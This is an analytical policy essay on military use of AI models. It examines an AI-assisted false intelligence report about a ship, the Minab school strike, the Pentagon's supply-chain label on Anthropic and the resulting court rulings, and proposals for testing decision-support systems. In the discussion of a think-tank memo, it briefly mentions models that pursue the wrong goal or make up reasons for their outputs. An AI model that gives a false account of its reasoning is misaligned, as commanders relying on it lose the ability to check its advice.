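Neither limit covered the uses most relevant to the ship report and the strike in Minab. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and a system that proposes targets for a person to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon. Yet according to Defense One, a company official's chief worry was that Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company also couldn't see what the military did with the model. Its officials learned only afterwards that the military had used their tools to plan the 3 January raid into Venezuela.

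This account comes from one unnamed official and doesn't show what tests Anthropic had run. It supports the claim that a supplier may know of weaknesses that its customer doesn't. It also counts against Anthropic, which was supplying a model for military work without a limit ruling out target lists. In a broader criticism in Opinio Juris, Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue that AI companies' "red lines" set a very low bar, because debating extreme cases distracts from the decision-support tools that the companies already help to build.

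### The Pentagon's case

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best argument for the Pentagon, which is that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold a tool or attach conditions to it creates a risk to operations even if it means no harm. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer whose base is under attack doesn't have time to wait for a company's approval.

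The Pentagon can also argue that a supplier's limits are unnecessary. The law of war already binds commanders, so a contract that allows every lawful use doesn't allow an unlawful attack. When AI is used for decision support, a person still approves each strike, and that person knows things about the operation that the supplier doesn't, including how bad the alternatives are.

Delay can also do harm. According to Shoker and Dorsey, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks". If a model can find a missile launcher before it fires, another month of testing may lead to deaths the model could have prevented. By this reasoning, a model only has to be better than what the staff would otherwise use.

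These arguments make a strong case about who should decide, but they don't provide the evidence needed to decide well. A commander with full legal authority over a strike may still not know how often the software confuses two buildings. To know whether staff do better with a model, the military has to compare those who use it with those who don't.

The claim that the law already binds commanders also depends on there being people to apply it. Shoker and Dorsey write that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and that Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the war with Iran.

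It is less clear how much testing the Pentagon does. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. This sounds more thorough than Kane and Chaudhry's account, in which the Pentagon relies on suppliers' benchmarks. Both accounts could be right. The court relied on Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't rebut, and the order doesn't give the test results or the number of trials. Approving a model for general use also doesn't validate it for target lists.

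The less testing there is, the more it matters who has the burden of proof. Suppose the military wants to use models for ten tasks. The models are good enough for seven and dangerous for three, but nobody has tested them. If critics must prove that a model is unfit, the military will use models for all ten tasks, including the three dangerous ones. If supporters must prove that a model is fit, the military will use models for none of the tasks, even the seven they could do well. With good tests, the military would use models for the same seven tasks under either rule.

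### The label and the courts

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, later pointed out that the second threat implied Claude was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

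On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next morning. Defense One reported that military planners were still using Claude in March, including in the Middle East.

The formal label followed on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as the first applied to an American company. The Pentagon relied on two statutes (A&O Shearman, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*). Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) summarises the second decision.

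| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Label unlawful | Label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Danger from Anthropic | No reason to think it would sabotage Claude | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's finding of a security risk |
| Evidence | Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model in military use | Limits built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users |
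| Pentagon's motive | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |

Neither ruling decided whether Claude is reliable enough to help choose targets. The statute in the California case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and a model can make many mistakes without anyone sabotaging it. The appeals court did consider Claude's behaviour, but the failures it cited were refusals. A refusal can be a serious problem in an operation, but the user notices it, whereas the analyst who wrote the false report about the Chinese ship got an answer and noticed nothing wrong.

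At a hearing in May, the judges came closer to addressing reliability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Anthropic could have made a similar argument to justify its limit on autonomous weapons. Michael has also said he worries about models that hallucinate or don't follow instructions. But if unpredictability is the danger, other companies' language models pose it too. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

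Replacing Claude will reduce errors only if the replacement makes fewer on the same tasks. Nothing in the California order suggests that the Pentagon compared their error rates before it chose the label.

Anthropic's supply-chain risk label was still in force in early December. After Lin's ruling, Michael announced that the company remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The September ruling then upheld the ban on the military and its contractors using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

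Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The court had not decided by 20 November, and no decision had been reported by early December.

### Which rules cover advice to commanders

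**Directive 3000.09**, last revised in 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets a person has selected. It requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but never clearly defines the quoted phrase.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not extend to decision-support systems. The military must test whether a missile goes where an officer sends it, but the directive sets no test for the software that recommended the target. In Minab the missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at, so complying with the directive would not have saved the children. The directive also did not apply to the false report about the ship, because a chatbot that helps write a report is not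 a weapon.

**The January 2026 AI strategy.** Hegseth set out the strategy in a memo of 9 January. In a section subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he orders officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a contract can still warn that it hasn't validated its model for target lists, but it can't forbid that use. The military then has to validate the model itself or use it unvalidated. The strategy would not have stopped either incident, and because it aims to give leading models to all three million personnel, it makes improvised uses like the analyst's more likely.

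**National Security Memorandum 25.** President Joe Biden signed this order on AI in national security in October 2024. Its accompanying framework contained two rules that bear directly on the incidents:

- Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that let readers recognise this.
- They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people who were responsible for the estimates.

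A warning at the top of the ship report might have led an officer to ask for the sources before any aircraft took off. But the analyst would have had to add it, and could have argued that the report rested on intercepted signals as well as a chatbot. The rule on casualty estimates would have helped less in Minab, because a system that lists the school as a naval building may give a low estimate of civilian casualties even if its arithmetic is correct. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, removing the presidential order behind these rules.

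**The duty to verify targets.** The law of war applies whether a target comes from a model, a database or an officer's memory. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Under another article, if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a normally civilian building for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it is not. The article names schools as an example of such buildings.

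The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Under the 2023 version of its Law of War Manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives.

This duty clearly covered the strike in Minab but didn't prevent it. The presumption protects a school only if someone has doubts about the target, and a database entry that reads "naval base" gives little reason for doubt. Much therefore depends on which precautions count as feasible. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the standard by making more precautions possible. If a program can compare a target list with public maps overnight, a commander who doesn't run it has a weaker excuse than one without such a program.

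The Pentagon could reply that what is feasible depends on the time available. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Lack of time is a reasonable defence when a target appeared an hour earlier, but a poor one when the target is a fixed building that had probably been on a list for years.

The law's main rule on checking targets would probably not have applied to the Chinese ship, because boarding a ship to search it is not normally an attack. The operation could still have led to a clash with a nuclear power.

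Britain's Ministry of Defence published **JSP 936**, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, from weapons to software that only gives advice. One of the principles behind it is that AI systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", which puts the burden of proof on those who want to use them.

Under a rule like this, someone should have assessed whether a chatbot was suitable for intelligence reports before the analyst used it for one. The rule would have done less to protect the school in Minab, because a tester could find that the planning software works as intended even though its database is ten years out of date. JSP 936 is also a ministry policy, not a law, and the principle sets no maximum error rate.

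### The senators' letter

In September 2026 three Democratic senators asked for investigations into both incidents. They were Mark Warner of the intelligence committee, Jack Reed of the armed services committee and Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence spending panel. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They wanted the two departments' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to information. They also asked whether AI had contributed to other serious targeting failures that the public hadn't heard about.

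That last request may be the most useful, since CNN's sources said that errors like the one about the ship had happened before. Without a count, nobody outside the government can tell whether the ship error was a rare accident or a common mistake that somebody happened to catch.

Unlike many news reports, the senators separate errors caused by outdated data from hallucinations. But they describe Minab as a strike in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated data. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because it isn't known whether anyone relied on Maven to check the false label. An inspector general with access to Maven's records could find out.

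The senators also want to make sure no intelligence report in circulation contains an error made by AI. The aim is sensible, but no test can prove that a system meets it. Even 30,000 trials without a mistake would not rule out an error rate of one in 10,000. It would be easier to enforce a rule that set a maximum error rate and required an analyst to open the source of any claim that might lead to an attack.

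The senators belong to the minority party, and their letter doesn't require an inspector general to act. The IANS report includes no response from Hegseth, Clayton or the watchdogs.

### The defence bill

Reed and Coons had already tried to change the law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework that largely follows their bill into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main provisions:

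- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon's operational testing office must ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

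The repository would be the most useful of these for the ship report. It could have warned other commands about earlier errors of this kind, though it couldn't have prevented the first. The testing requirement is the most relevant to Minab, if the tests cover the data a system runs on. Testing would also need money, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds.

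Supervision and a stop button would have made no difference in Minab, because commanders could already call off the strike but had no reason to. A provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to a defense bill would not have helped either. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe it as a way to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, but people with full authority will still attack the wrong building if their target list is false.

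In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's steps but saw important gaps in the protection of civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

The newest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft dated 8 December that was not yet law on 9 December. Its title on research and testing has sections on a test and evaluation repository, on regional test hubs and on a trial of data-security software for AI systems. None of the section headings in that title mentions human judgement, decision support or near misses. If the Senate's framework survived the negotiations, it is probably in another part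 of the bill. *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) describes the draft as an attempt to rein in Hegseth.

Even a strong provision might take a long time to have any effect. Congress authorised a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models in Section 1533 of the previous year's defence act, but the team still didn't exist in August.

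### Three proposals

In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways urge the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack that involves such a system. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage. Systems would keep logs and a readable record of their reasoning, and lawyers would review the systems as they review new weapons. They also call for more testing, standards for buying AI, and training for operators and commanders in how the systems fail.

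Training might have helped the analyst, who apparently didn't suspect that a chatbot could misjudge a ship's cargo. But in the trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to question AI output still followed much of the AI's bad advice. The rule on reviewing targets might not have applied to the ship, since the chatbot produced an intelligence report, not a target. In Minab, the target seems to have come from an old list, not from AI, so a rule about AI-generated targets might not have covered it either.

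The memo names outdated data as a danger, but most of its technical proposals deal with enemies who tamper with a model and models that pursue the wrong goal. Neither is a known cause of either incident. The memo also calls for "faithful" records of a model's reasoning, because a model can make up its reasons, but a buyer would need a way to test whether the records are faithful.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, holds that generative AI, which includes language models, is too inaccurate for targeting. A ban based on this view has the practical advantage of not relying on tired reviewers to catch errors or on the Pentagon to run tests it has been slow to organise.

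A ban would have stopped the ship report only if it covered intelligence analysis as well as targeting. That much larger ban would also deprive analysts of summaries and translations that are usually right. It would probably not have stopped the Minab strike, because the false label was in the database before any language model could read it. A broad ban might even have removed one chance to catch the mistake. A language model could search the internet for schools near each planned target and send any matches to an analyst, and an invented school would take only a few minutes to check. General claims about accuracy also go out of date as models improve.

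Shoker and Dorsey address the burden of proof most directly. They want states to show that a system can work within the law before deploying it. Testers would examine the whole arrangement, including the model, the data, the screens, the operators, the chain of command and the speed of work, in realistic conditions. Independent inspectors would audit the results, and the public would see enough to judge them.

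In the ship case, this would have worked only if the military had blocked untested uses of chatbots, because the analyst had found a new use for a general-purpose tool. A test of analysts using such a tool at their normal workload could well have shown that some pass on claims without opening the sources.

Their proposal would have had its best chance in Minab, because it covers the data. Suppose that 1% of the entries on a long target list are out of date. A tester picks 300 entries at random and compares each with a recent image. The chance of finding at least one outdated entry is

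1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The sample would include the school in Minab only by luck. But if about three of the 300 entries were bad, commanders could expect roughly ten bad entries among the first 1,000 targets, which would be a strong reason to check them all before the war began.

Shoker and Dorsey's example shows why the test should measure accuracy as well as speed. The Pentagon reports that its civilian protection centre built a layer of information about civilians for Maven, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified that figure, and it doesn't show whether the faster check finds more schools or fewer.

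The main objection to their proposal is that fully testing every system with every new model could leave soldiers without useful tools for months. The Pentagon could limit the delay by requiring proof first for uses that can lead directly to an attack, and by letting staff use models for low-risk work in the meantime. But the ship report shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of use, since within days a summary can become the reason for boarding a ship. Checking the target list doesn't have to wait for any of this. At an hour per entry, two analysts could examine a sample of 300 in about four weeks.
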